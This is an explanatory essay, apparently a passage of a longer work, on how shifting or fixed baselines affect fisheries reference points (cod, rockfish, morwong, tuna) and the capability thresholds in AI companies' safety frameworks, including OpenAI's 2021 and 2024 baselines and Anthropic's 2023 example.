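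Estimates of a stock's size relative to its unfished level can change greatly between assessments, as they did for canary rockfish off the US West Coast. The council classes rockfish as overfished below 25% of their unfished size. An assessment in 2005 put the canary stock at about 9%, and one in 2007 put it at about 32%. A fish that can live for 80 years does not multiply that fast, and most of the change came from the model, including a different assumption about how well the stock reproduces when it is small. By 2009 the estimate had fallen to about 24%, below the overfished threshold again. The rebuilding plan stayed in force throughout because West Coast plans end only when a stock reaches its target of 40%.

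Historians can sometimes supply data that a model lacks. In *The history of ocean resources*, Rosenberg, Bolster and colleagues (2005) used the logbooks of schooners from Beverly, Massachusetts, to estimate the size of the cod population on Canada's Scotian Shelf in 1852. Captains recorded their position and catch every day. They also noted the ships they hailed, often with those ships' catch so far, so the logs mention 1,313 vessels from other ports.

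The logs were probably kept honestly. Owners paid fishermen by the number of fish, merchants bought by weight, and a federal subsidy depended on the size of the vessel, so nobody gained by inventing figures. Historians can compare the logs of two ships that met if both logs survive.

The method estimates the original size of a stock from falling catch rates. Suppose crews catch 100 fish a day at first, and 75 a day after the fleet has removed 1,000 tonnes. If the catch rate is proportional to the stock, the fleet has removed a quarter of the stock, which was originally about 4,000 tonnes. In the real data, the catch per day, adjusted for vessel size, fell by more than half between 1852 and 1859. Rosenberg and colleagues used a version of this calculation that also allows for natural deaths and for young fish joining the stock, and estimated that there were 1.26 million tonnes of cod in 1852.

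Leaving out the Beverly vessels that fished the shelf for only part of the season lowers that figure by just 4,000 tonnes, but changing the biological assumptions affects it much more. Raising the assumed share of cod that die of natural causes each year from 20% to 30% lowers the estimate to 947,000 tonnes. If the stock replaces its natural losses at only three-quarters of the assumed rate, the estimate rises by 54%, to about 1.9 million tonnes.

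This uncertainty is large enough to change a stock's status. Canadian scientists estimated that total cod biomass in the area peaked at nearly 300,000 tonnes in the 1980s. That is about 24% of 1.26 million tonnes and about 32% of 947,000, so the 1980s stock would be below a 25% limit using the first figure and above it using the second. The comparison is rough, since the Canadian estimate covers a larger area and includes young fish. Even 1.26 million tonnes is not an unfished size, because commercial boats had worked the region since at least 1539.

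### One stock, two baselines

Suppose a stock weighed 1,000 tonnes before anyone fished it, had fallen to 500 tonnes by the time surveys began, and now weighs 180 tonnes. Its managers class a stock as overfished when it falls below 25% of its baseline. The stock is at 18% of its unfished size but 36% of its size at the first survey, so it counts as overfished only if managers use the unfished size as the baseline.

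The 40:10 rule also allows fishing at 27% of the full rate if managers measure the stock against its unfished size, but at 87% if they measure it against the first survey. If they take 500 tonnes as the unfished size and aim for 40% of it, their target is 200 tonnes and they think they have nearly reached it. The true unfished size gives a target of 400 tonnes. Using 500 tonnes also halves their estimate of the maximum sustainable yield, from 100 tonnes to 50, so they won't expect the larger catches that a rebuilt stock could provide.

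The damage compounds if the baseline moves again. If each generation of managers takes the stock it inherits as its baseline and lets it fall to 25% of that, a stock of 1,000 tonnes falls to 250, then to about 63, then to about 16. After three generations it is below 2% of its original size, even though every generation followed the rule. A ratio test against the previous AI model has the same flaw in the opposite direction, because total uplift can keep growing while every model passes.

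A limit of "20% of B0" is a ratio to a fixed quantity, unfished biomass, although it sounds absolute next to a remembered baseline. Each new assessment can replace the estimate of B0. These revisions are a nuisance, but they can go either way, as they did for canary rockfish. A remembered baseline is worse because it falls as the stock declines.

Scotian Shelf cod are a real example of how the choice of baseline changes a stock's classification. In the early 2000s the total stock was below 50,000 tonnes, about 4% of the 1852 estimate and roughly 17% of the 1980s peak. Under New Zealand's rule, it would count as collapsed against the 1852 baseline but only depleted against the 1980s one. A scientist who started work in the 1980s and used the stock's size at the time as the baseline would have underestimated the loss.

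### Pauly's argument

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named this mistake in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the stock sizes and mix of species at the start of its career as normal, and measures later losses from there. By the time the next generation starts work, stocks have fallen further, and that lower level becomes the new normal. A species can therefore all but disappear while each generation records only a moderate decline.

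Pauly says in Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"* that he wrote the one-page essay quickly, because a journal editor needed to replace a piece that another contributor had failed to deliver.

His remedy was to treat old anecdotes as data. He pointed out that astronomers use ancient sightings of sunspots and exploding stars, while fisheries scientists had no accepted way to use similar accounts. In the 1920s, for example, a colleague's grandfather was annoyed by bluefin tuna that kept tangling themselves in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden. The story contains no tonnage, but it is evidence that a large predator was common where a young biologist in 1995 would not have expected one.

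Pauly supported his argument with some examples, and others later looked for more evidence. For *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005), Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues interviewed 108 Mexican fishers from three generations, in a region where fish had declined steeply over about 60 years. When asked which species and fishing sites had once been plentiful but were now depleted, old fishers named five times as many species and four times as many sites as young fishers did. Some old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day ever as young fishers had on theirs.

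Those numbers alone do not show that anyone's baseline had shifted, because a man of 70 has had more time to watch species disappear than a man of 25. The stronger evidence is that few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common.

*Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* used a different method for the same sea, turning interviews into estimates of abundance over time that scientists could compare with known trends. Older fishers again tended to report larger declines since 1970 than younger ones did.

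The contrast is sharper in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil. According to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, 73% of the older beach-net fishermen recognised one species of shark as overexploited, while beginners believed it was naturally rare there. This is close to what Pauly described, because the beginners had noticed that the shark was scarce but explained it wrongly. Young spearfishers likewise did not list several snappers and groupers that older men regarded as depleted.

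### Trophy photographs from Key West

Interviews depend on memory, so records made at the time are valuable. Day-trip fishing boats in Key West, Florida, used to hang their passengers' biggest catches on a board at the dock, where a professional photographer took pictures. For *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, McClenachan used pictures from 1956 to 1985 and took new ones in 2007 on the same docks, where the same two companies were still running trips. The boards had not changed size, so McClenachan could use them to measure the lengths of 1,275 fish, then convert those lengths into weights with standard formulas for each species.

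The average trophy fish shrank 88%, from 19.9 kilograms in the late 1950s to 2.3 kilograms in 2007. Large groupers made up two-thirds of the displayed weight in the late 1950s, but by 2007 most of the fish were small snappers. Yet a day's fishing cost about the same throughout, between $40 and $48 in 2007 dollars. Official surveys from 1982 to 2006 show no significant change in the number of trips from Key West or passengers per trip.

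The evidence that the fish shrank is strong. Florida banned fishing for the two largest groupers in the 1990s, which would have removed them from the boards anyway, but the decline remains significant without the banned species. August catches were smaller than average in the 1950s, and McClenachan took some of the modern photographs in August, but only 45 of the 410 modern fish came from that month. Apart from sharks and the protected groupers, the fish did not get significantly smaller within each group, but passengers were catching smaller kinds of fish.

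The photographs do not show what the passengers thought. McClenachan infers a shifted baseline from the stable price, reasoning that customers who knew what they were missing would pay less or stay at home. That is plausible, but a tourist may be paying for a day on the water, and few visitors in 2007 would have had expectations formed in 1957. McClenachan says that the pricing observations need further analysis. The 1950s were not a pristine baseline either, because commercial boats had been catching large groupers there since at least the 1880s and a shark fishery had thinned out the reef sharks in the 1930s and 1940s.

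### Doubts about the evidence

In *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009), Papworth and colleagues distinguished two ways a baseline can shift. In generational amnesia, young people never learn what conditions were like before their time. In personal amnesia, people forget what they saw and come to believe that conditions have always been as they are now.

Comparing the answers of old and young fishers can reveal generational amnesia, where the old remember what the young were never told, but it misses personal amnesia. If the old fishers have forgotten too, everyone gives similar answers even though the whole community has lost its baseline. Older people can correct generational amnesia by talking to younger ones, but only a record from the time can correct personal amnesia.

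Older and younger people's perceptions can also differ where fish stocks have not changed, if older people misremember the past as richer than it was. Researchers call this a memory illusion. To rule it out, they need independent evidence of what happened to the fish, as well as evidence that perceptions differ.

Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies that compared perceptions of the environment across ages or years of experience. Of the 77 measures in these studies, 64 pointed clearly one way or the other, and older people held the higher baseline in 55 of those (86%). The pattern was strongest for natural resources, mostly fisheries, where it appeared in 22 of 23 measures. For climate, it appeared in 24 of the 31 clear measures.

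The method counts votes, so a small survey with a faint difference weighs as much as a large one with a big difference. The 86% also leaves out 13 measures with unclear or conflicting results, and including them lowers the share to 71%. Fisheries researchers often set out to find an age effect, and Soga and Gaston suspect that studies that found none may have gone unpublished. They think memory illusions are unlikely to explain much, since the environment really was getting worse in almost all of the places studied, but most studies lacked precise historical records to check this against.

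All 73 studies questioned people of different ages at one point in time, rather than following the same people for years. Older and younger people also differ in upbringing and occupation, which could produce a gap in their answers even if the population's baseline had not changed. In one Italian study, the youngest fishers listed over 80% fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest, while other studies found hardly any difference.

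*Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* uses a simulation to make up for the lack of long studies. Simulated people live through centuries of weather and record the events they consider extreme, comparing each event with either their own lifetime or an archive of everything since the simulation began. The researchers measure how closely the records in each setting follow the simulated climate. They find signs of generational amnesia in the historical record of climate extremes, which gives some support to Pauly's idea, though in a field far from fishing.

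Pauly's claim was about scientists, the group with the least evidence. About 80% of the measures in the review by Soga and Gaston concern people such as fishers and farmers, and few involve scientists or officials. For *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?* (2021), Jones, Turvey and Papworth interviewed 44 people who managed or monitored birds in England or set targets for them. More experienced interviewees did not give significantly different figures for the current, maximum or target numbers of six species. The sample was small, but the researchers calculated that any effect a larger one detected would have been too slight to matter much in practice.

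Professionals may do better because they have records to consult. Modern stock assessments usually include the historical catch, or estimate how depleted a stock already was when good data began, so a scientist who started work last year does not have to use last year's stock as the baseline. Scotian Shelf cod provide some evidence that this works. Rosenberg and colleagues compared their logbook estimate for 1852 with a carrying capacity that other scientists had calculated from data collected in the second half of the twentieth century. The carrying capacity was 1.15 million tonnes, within 10% of the logbook estimate.

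That agreement supports an estimate of about 1.2 million tonnes for what the shelf could once hold. Managers who rebuild towards it today also assume that the shelf can still hold as much. If the water has warmed or the cod's prey has moved away, even an accurate figure for 1852 could set a target that the stock would never reach, however strictly fishing was limited.

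## Fisheries reference points that move with the environment

A stock can fall far below its old unfished size (B0) because boats caught the fish, because the sea now supports fewer of them, or both. Penney, Bessell-Browne and colleagues (2024) report in *Implementation of dynamic reference points and harvest strategies* that several stocks off southeast Australia have not recovered to their targets even though managers cut catches substantially.

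Some managers therefore let the baseline move with the environment. They can re-estimate the stock's unfished size for every year, which gives dynamic B0. Or they can decide that productivity dropped around a particular date, a change fisheries scientists call a regime shift, and use a lower B0 from then on.

### Rerunning history without the boats

Scientists calculate dynamic B0 with the same model that they use to estimate the stock's actual history.

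1. They fit the model to the catches, surveys and ages of sampled fish. This gives the number of young fish that joined the stock each year, called recruitment, and a curve showing how many young a spawning stock of a given size produces on average.
2. For each year, they compare actual recruitment with the curve. The difference is that year's recruitment deviation.
3. They run the model again from the start with every catch set to zero, but keep the yearly deviations.
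4. They divide the actual stock by the stock in the run without fishing.

Suppose the curve predicts 100,000 young fish one year and only 60,000 arrive, 0.6 of the predicted number. Without fishing, more adults would have spawned, and the curve might predict 140,000. The scientists apply the same 0.6 and add 84,000 young fish to the imaginary unfished stock. They count the drop from 140,000 to 84,000 as the effect of the environment, and the drop from 84,000 to 60,000 as the effect of fishing.

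The unfished biomass in year y is then the sum over all ages a of

R(y − a) × S(a) × w(a).

Here R(y − a) is the number of young fish that joined the stock in year y − a in the run without fishing, S(a) is the share that survive natural causes to age a, and w(a) is the average spawning weight of a fish of that age. For a long-lived species, one year with few young fish barely changes the total, but many such years in a row change it noticeably.

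The stock in the previous section once weighed 1,000 tonnes and now weighs 180. If recruitment has run at around 0.6 of the expected level for long enough, the stock might weigh only 600 tonnes today even without fishing. It would then be at 30% of dynamic B0, above the 25% limit, despite being at 18% of its original size. By this calculation, the environment accounts for 400 of the 820 missing tonnes and fishing for the other 420.

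Measuring the same stock against its size at the first survey, 500 tonnes, gave 36%. Both adjustments lower the baseline, but the 500 tonnes was low because boats had already taken half the stock, so using it hides part of the damage that the limit is supposed to detect. Using the 600 tonnes hides none of that damage, because only the environment made it low.

A stock can be badly depleted against both a fixed and a dynamic baseline. A 2020 assessment put redfish off southeast Australia at 3% of their fixed B0. Their dynamic B0 stayed above the fixed figure until about 2013, so their status is nearly as bad against the dynamic baseline. By contrast, Penney and colleagues found that silver warehou in the same fishery were close to their limit against the fixed B0 but close to their target against the dynamic one.

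### Pacific tuna

The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) uses a moving baseline in its limit for bigeye, skipjack and yellowfin tuna. Its 2023 measure for tropical tuna gives the limit as 20% of the estimated recent average spawning biomass in the absence of fishing. The limit depends on which years count as recent, which Berger, Pilling and colleagues (2013) examined for the commission in *Determination of appropriate time-windows for calculation of depletion-based limit reference points*.

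Forecasts also depend on which rate of recruitment, the arrival of young fish, is assumed. The commission wanted to keep the ratio of bigeye biomass to unfished biomass at or above its 2012–2015 average. WCPFC advice showed that fishing could rise by 38% from its 2016–2018 level if recruitment stayed at the recent rate, with a 3% risk of breaching the limit. If recruitment returned to its long-term average, fishing could rise by only 22%, with a 14% risk. Both risks are within the 20% maximum for rules the commission had agreed to consider, according to WCPFC's *Timeline of Harvest Strategy Development for Four Tuna Stocks in the WCPO* (2025).

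For South Pacific albacore, the WCPFC set its interim target 4% below the stock's average ratio to unfished biomass in 2017–2019. That was 47% when the commission adopted it. After a new assessment in 2024, the commission's scientists put the target at 50% under the same wording, because they had revised their estimate of the ratio for those three years.

The commission is still extending the approach. According to WCPFC (2026), it has a harvest strategy in operation for skipjack and is speeding up work on strategies for bigeye and yellowfin.

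### Jackass morwong

The eastern stock of jackass morwong, a fish that trawlers catch off southeast Australia, is the best-known case of resetting the baseline after a regime shift. Since 2010, its assessments have assumed that productivity dropped in 1988 and have used an unfished stock size 70% lower from 1988 onward.

This decision changed the stock's official status. The fishery's limit is 20% of B0 and its target is 48%. Measured against the original B0, the stock had fallen below the limit in 2000 and reached 8% by 2017. With B0 set 70% lower, the 2017 level is about 27% of B0, which is above the limit. Using dynamic B0 gives nearly the same result, because dynamic B0 had fallen to 28% of the original B0 by 2017.

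There were good reasons to suspect that changes in the ocean had reduced the stock's productivity. Young morwong drift offshore for unusually long before they settle, which exposes them to changes in currents, and the drop in productivity coincided with a southward shift in those currents. A 2013 simulation study cited by Penney and colleagues found that wrongly assuming productivity had not shifted was riskier for the stock than wrongly assuming it had. A model that assumes the old level of recruitment will probably keep forecasting recoveries that never come.

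The stock fell below its limit even with the lower baseline. Status of Australian Fish Stocks' *Jackass Morwong* (2023) reports that the 2021 assessment put the stock at 14% of its unfished level and led to a recommended catch of zero. An earlier recommendation had averaged 270 tonnes a year. The 2021 assessment still included the 1988 shift. If the 14% is a share of the lowered baseline, the stock was at only about 4% of its original unfished size.

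The same assessment found a steady decline in productivity since 1990 and fishing above the target rate in 27 of the previous 30 years. Penney and colleagues attribute more of the stock's decline to the environment, with fishing near its target until 1995 and moderately above it from 1996 to 2014. The two accounts are compatible, because a stock that produces fewer young each year can withstand less fishing. But neither account fits well with a single step down in 1988, after which productivity would have settled at a new level. Penney and colleagues recommend dynamic B0 for morwong instead.

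Re-basing also made the published percentages easy to misread. The Australian Marine Conservation Society, a campaign group, objected in a media release that the previous year's official report had put morwong at 30% of its "pre-fishing population". That figure probably used the lowered baseline, in which case the stock was at about 9% of its size before fishing.

### Simulated fisheries

Researchers can test a harvest rule before anyone uses it. They simulate a fish stock and its assessment from imperfect data, set the catch by the rule, and repeat this over simulated decades. Penney and colleagues did this for silver warehou, tiger flathead and eastern school whiting, simulating 50 years in which natural deaths or recruitment changed.

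The rule based on dynamic B0 gave slightly higher and steadier catches and was less likely to close the fishery, but it left fewer fish in the sea. Stocks fell below 20% of their original B0, as might be expected when the limit can fall. More worryingly, they also failed to reach the target measured against dynamic B0, the rule's own standard. The rule based on fixed B0 kept stocks above that 20% limit and at the dynamic target.

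The simulated assessments did not fully account for changing productivity, so their estimates were biased, and the bias was larger under the dynamic rules. Penney and colleagues say further work is needed to understand why. A moving baseline that works well with perfect information can therefore do worse than a fixed one when assessments are biased.

They also tested compromises, including one in which the target moves with dynamic B0 but the limit stays at 20% of the original B0. The limit is meant to keep enough adults in the sea for the stock to rebuild, and a stock may need those adults whatever made it shrink. The drawback is that a fishery may close because of a decline that fishing did not cause.

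### Lower baselines and harder fishing

Managers should not necessarily lower the baseline, even if scientists know exactly how the environment has changed. Szuwalski, Hollowed and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unintended consequences of climate-adaptive fisheries management targets* that lowering it often puts more pressure on stocks that are already struggling.

For example, suppose the 1,000-tonne stock's carrying capacity falls to 600 tonnes while its growth rate r stays at 0.4, and managers use the sloping 40:10 rule. The 180 tonnes in the sea are 18% of the old baseline, so the rule lets boats fish at 27% of the full rate. They are 30% of the new baseline, which raises the limit to 67%. Updating the baseline therefore allows two and a half times as much fishing, even though the environment has got worse.

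The first two rows of this table show where the stock eventually settles. In the last two rows, carrying capacity stays at 1,000 tonnes and the growth rate halves to 0.2, which halves the fishing rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield.

| What the environment changed | Managers' response | Stock settles at | Yearly catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity falls to 600 tonnes | Keep the old reference points | 350 tonnes | 58 tonnes |
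| Capacity falls to 600 tonnes | Update them | 300 tonnes | 60 tonnes |
| Growth rate falls to 0.2 | Keep the old reference points | 308 tonnes | 43 tonnes |
| Growth rate falls to 0.2 | Update them | 500 tonnes | 50 tonnes |

When capacity falls, updating the targets increases catch by 3% but leaves 14% fewer fish. Szuwalski and colleagues found a similar trade-off in models fitted to 539 real stocks, in which capacity fell by about half for some stocks and rose by about half for the others. Among the declining stocks, updating the targets increased catch by 10% but left 34% less fish.

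Updating the targets looks even less favourable in their projection for snow crab in the eastern Bering Sea, where shrinking sea ice is expected to reduce recruitment. Adaptive targets gave 19% more catch in the 2030s, but from 2050 the old targets gave 10% more catch and left 28% more crab. More natural deaths would make matters worse, because crabs that will soon die anyway are worth catching sooner, so the model then recommends a higher harvest rate as well as a lower target.

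*Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity* (2026) supports the opposite conclusion. It examined three stocks in which the relationship between the numbers of spawning adults and young changed over time, and found that adaptive rules could maintain biomass better in unproductive periods and raise catches in productive ones. The studies may differ because they changed different things. The last two rows of the table show that updating the rule helps both the stock and the fishery when the stock's growth rate falls, because the old rule would allow too much fishing.

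Managers have differed on whether to move targets when the environment changes. Managers of Tanner crab in the eastern Bering Sea redefined their targets in 2013 and allowed higher harvest rates, partly because the assessment method had also changed. Managers of jack mackerel in the South Pacific kept targets close to the old ones despite a run of poor recruitment, to give the stock a better chance of rebuilding. Szuwalski and colleagues think keeping the old targets is an acceptable starting point, but concede that the targets may then no longer reflect what the stock can produce.

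### Telling the sea's effect from the boats'

All of this assumes that scientists can separate the effects of fishing from those of the environment, and often they can't. In the recruitment example, 60,000 young fish arrived when the curve predicted 100,000, and the difference was attributed to the environment. But suppose the curve is wrong, and a stock that small should produce only 60,000. Then recruitment was normal, the run without fishing gains 140,000 young fish instead of 84,000, and fishing caused the whole shortfall.

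Scientists describe the curve's shape by its steepness, the share of unfished recruitment that a stock still produces at 20% of its unfished size. They often have to assume this value, and if they set it too high, the calculation will count losses from fishing as environmental. Dynamic B0 also assumes that fishing doesn't affect natural deaths, growth or the yearly deviations. If trawling damaged the places where young fish live, the model would treat the damage as a worse environment and lower the baseline.

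Statistical analysis doesn't settle the question either. A 2024 analysis that Penney and colleagues cite found no significant link between spawning biomass and recruitment in 57% of 432 stocks. The number of regime shifts it found depended heavily on the detection method.

In 2015 Klaer and colleagues proposed scoring the evidence for a regime shift on four questions, with up to three points for each. A stock needs at least 7 of the 12 points to qualify.

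| Question | No points | Three points |
|---|---|---|
| How long has productivity looked different? | Less than one generation of fish | Several generations and many regular assessments |
| How reliable are the assessment's data? | Nobody knows how uncertain they are | Scientists understand them well and have removed or measured most of the uncertainty |
| Does the assessment model support a shift? | Scientists have not identified what changed in the population | The change agrees with a separate model of the ecosystem |
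| What caused it? | Unknown | A comprehensive ecosystem model reproduces the pattern |

Only the first question measures a change in productivity, and the others test whether to believe it. Penney and colleagues applied the scheme to nine stocks. Morwong scored 9 and eastern gemfish 7, while no other stock scored above 4. Redfish got no points on the third question, because overfishing was enough to explain their poor recruitment.

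The scheme makes people state their reasons, but the threshold is hard to defend. Morwong, the only stock for which managers have accepted a regime shift, scored exactly 7 in the original study. Gemfish's score rose from 6 to 7 because scientists better understood how currents affect the larvae, although nobody had updated the main stock assessment for over a decade.

Many of the officials, scientists and environmental groups that Penney and colleagues consulted wanted clear proof before managers relaxed any rule, and some wanted to know the exact biological mechanism. The researchers replied that nobody is likely to identify the mechanism beyond doubt for long-lived fish trawled near the seabed. Environmental groups and government departments were generally reluctant to blame environmental change. Their caution is understandable, because if managers wrongly blame the environment, boats can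 keep fishing a stock that they have depleted.

### Revisions that have little to do with the sea

Many reference points move because scientists change their methods. *Moving reference point goalposts and implications for fisheries sustainability* (Silvar-Viladomiu, Minto and colleagues, 2021) traces revisions for stocks that the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea assesses, mostly in the northeast Atlantic. Between 2011 and 2019, reference points changed for 50 stocks, or 64% of those with usable estimates. In single revisions, the biomass level that triggers cuts in fishing rose by 145% for North Sea plaice and fell by 64% for Rockall haddock.

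New definitions and new technical methods were the most important reasons for revisions to reference points. For example, changes in how scientists defined the target fishing rate explained about 40% of the variation in the size of its revisions. Changes in which years of recruitment data they used, where a suspected regime shift would show up, explained about 6%.

These revisions had large effects on individual stocks, but on average stocks looked neither healthier nor less healthy afterwards. This is some evidence that movable reference points don't always drift towards leniency, at least where outside experts review the methods every few years. The evidence covers less than a decade, though, and an average can hide steady movement in a single stock. The target fishing rate for Baltic sprat, for instance, moved in the same direction at every revision.

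Silvar-Viladomiu and colleagues recommend publishing reference points as a series, with a log of every change and the reason for it, as software developers do. They would also judge a stock's past status against the reference point for that time, not the latest one. Without the log, a reader who sees a stock move from "overfished" to "healthy" cannot tell whether the fish recovered or the reference point changed.

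## AI thresholds tied to a fixed date

An AI company can fix a baseline by tying it to a specific year. OpenAI does this in three of its thresholds and Anthropic in one. Google DeepMind and the California legislature give no year and instead describe a world without modern AI. These counterfactual baselines can still move.

| Who set it | What it covers | Baseline | Kind of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
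| OpenAI | Help for novices making biological or chemical weapons | Tools available in 2021 | Fixed |
| OpenAI | Help for its own researchers | The same researchers in 2024 | Fixed |
| OpenAI | Pace of AI progress | Progress in 2024 | Fixed |
| Anthropic | Help with novel biological or chemical weapons | The best AI models of 2023, as an example | Fixed, if Anthropic keeps to its example |
| Anthropic | Pace of AI progress | The faster of two rates without significant help from AI | Part historical, part counterfactual |
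| Google DeepMind | Help with weapons | A world without generative AI | Counterfactual |
| Google DeepMind | Pace of AI progress | "Historical rates" | Unclear |
| California | Which harms count as catastrophic risk | Public information from sources other than large AI models | Counterfactual |

### From the search engine to 2021

In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI both described a model that was not yet dangerous by comparing it to a search engine. Anthropic's first policy placed a model at the second safety level if the model's advice on weapons was too unreliable to use or no better than what a search engine could provide. OpenAI's first framework rated a model as low risk if it was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. Search engines now use AI, so they are no longer a baseline without AI.

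The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a 2021 baseline for its "High" threshold in biology and chemistry. A model reaches this level if, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI must then strengthen security, and must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing the model outside the company.

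The baseline year predates ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. It still includes a language model, GPT-3, which developers could already use, but that model was far weaker than its successors.

Two other parts of the wording matter as much as the year. "Unlimited access" makes the comparison group stronger because paid journals and specialist programs count as available even to someone who could not afford them. A model therefore does not give uplift merely by saving the novice the cost of a subscription. The help must also enable the novice to create the threat. This condition is absolute, so a large relative gain on a tiny success rate would probably not be enough.

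OpenAI also mentions 2021 in its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. One requires the harm to be "net new", meaning that nobody could currently cause it with existing tools "(e.g., available as of 2021)" and without frontier AI. This ties the baseline to 2021 less firmly than the High threshold does, because "currently" and "existing" refer to the present and 2021 is only an example. If cheap laboratory services let novices make a weapon without AI in 2028, OpenAI could conclude that the danger was no longer net new, but under the High threshold it would still compare the model with tools available in 2021.

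OpenAI's top level for biology, "Critical", has no baseline, and neither does its Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches the biology level by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by completing the whole process of engineering or synthesising a biological threat without human help when connected to the right equipment. It can reach the cybersecurity level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems on its own. Absolute thresholds suit tasks that a model does entirely by itself, because testers don't need to subtract what a person could do without it.

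An absolute threshold of this kind slowed OpenAI's work in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. The company had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of a separate security incident, and was holding back its largest planned training run.

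OpenAI also announced then that it would revise the framework. Most of the existing text dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Zhu (2026) counted only two versions from OpenAI in *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers change these documents, so the April 2025 wording was still the latest at that point. The revised framework may or may not keep the years in its thresholds.

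OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for regulators in May 2026, still uses search engines as a baseline. Tier 2 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks repeats the 2021 baseline almost word for word. Tier 1, the level below, covers models that offer minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", without specifying a year.

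The two tiers can therefore overlap. A model that tells novices roughly what a 2026 search engine, including its AI-written answers, would tell them belongs in Tier 1. If the model's answers are also much more useful than anything novices could find in 2021, it belongs in Tier 2 as well. OpenAI would presumably apply the higher tier, but the model reaches that tier only because the baseline is fixed at 2021.

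### Anthropic's example of 2023

Anthropic added a baseline year to its threshold much later. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, included a threshold for novel weapons with no stated baseline. The threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with experts, make chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

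In May Anthropic rewrote this threshold to fit its threat model better. The version in force from July covers models that can stand in for scarce human experts. A model crosses the threshold if a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes could use it to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish, when the team would "otherwise" have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote to "otherwise" gives the example of "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023".

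Without that footnote, someone could argue in 2027 that the team would otherwise have used a rival's model, so no single model replaces the specialist. Meta's "this particular model" test had this problem. A fixed year avoids it by excluding all recent models from the comparison.

The new threshold covers smaller disasters than the old one did, because it includes weapons with consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19. But to cross it, a model now has to replace the specialist. A model that did half of the specialist's work might have counted as giving significant help in February, and probably does not cross the threshold now.

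A 2023 baseline is also more lenient towards developers than a 2021 baseline, because it includes GPT-4 and its contemporaries. In the earlier seven-model example, suppose the best model available in 2023 was model 2, with which 12% of novices succeed. A 10-point margin then puts the reference point at 22%, and model 4 is the first to reach it. If the baseline is instead the 5% who succeed without AI, the reference point is 15%, and model 3 is the first to reach it. Moving the baseline from 2021 to 2023 therefore delays the crossing by one model in this example, and moving it to 2025 would delay it by several more.

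Anthropic's commitment also mentions 2023 only as an example. Zhu's method for deciding whether a company has changed a commitment treats anything introduced by "for example" as an illustration that the rule doesn't depend on. By that reasoning, Anthropic could delete the reference to 2023 without formally changing its commitment, but OpenAI could not delete 2021 from its High threshold, because the year is part of the rule. Anthropic's sentence also describes specialist knowledge as "currently" the main barrier to new weapons, so someone could argue that the main barrier has since changed.

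Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, the one most like OpenAI's, covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. It still has no written baseline, although the Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that Anthropic's testers have used a 2023 baseline to judge such help.

### Doubling the pace of AI research

The companies also set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, because dangerous abilities could then arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. The indicator for these thresholds is usually the rate of progress, and the natural comparison is with past progress.

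OpenAI has two thresholds tied to a fixed date. A model is High if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". The date fixes the comparison, but it is awkward to apply to researchers who joined after 2024 and have no 2024 baseline at the company. OpenAI's researchers already had some help from AI in 2024, so this baseline, like Anthropic's, includes some AI use.

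One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold is to cause a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that the 2024 progress took about 20 weeks. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

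Anthropic has changed its comparable threshold several times. It added one for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025, with one part for models that could fully automate entry-level research work and the other for a dramatic acceleration in the growth of effective computing power. By February 2026 Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first part, but it reported that this was becoming difficult to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. The first part had no baseline, so a threshold can be hard to measure even without one.

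Later that month, version 3.0 replaced both with a single working definition that used a fixed baseline. A model would cross the threshold if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

Readers noticed that the sentence could refer to either the speed of overall progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic settled on overall progress. An example in the current version, published in July, shows how much the two differ.

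Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power for training as the year before, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit. Effective computing power then grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years into one. Because the growth multiplies, this requires a 9 × 9, or 81-fold, increase rather than an 18-fold one.

If p is the increase in the year being judged and b is the increase in a normal year, the number of normal years that fit into it is

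log p / log b.

If a normal year brings a 9-fold increase, an 81-fold increase equals 2 normal years. Doubling the yearly improvements in computing power and algorithms from 3-fold to 6-fold each gives only a 36-fold increase, or about 1.6 normal years.

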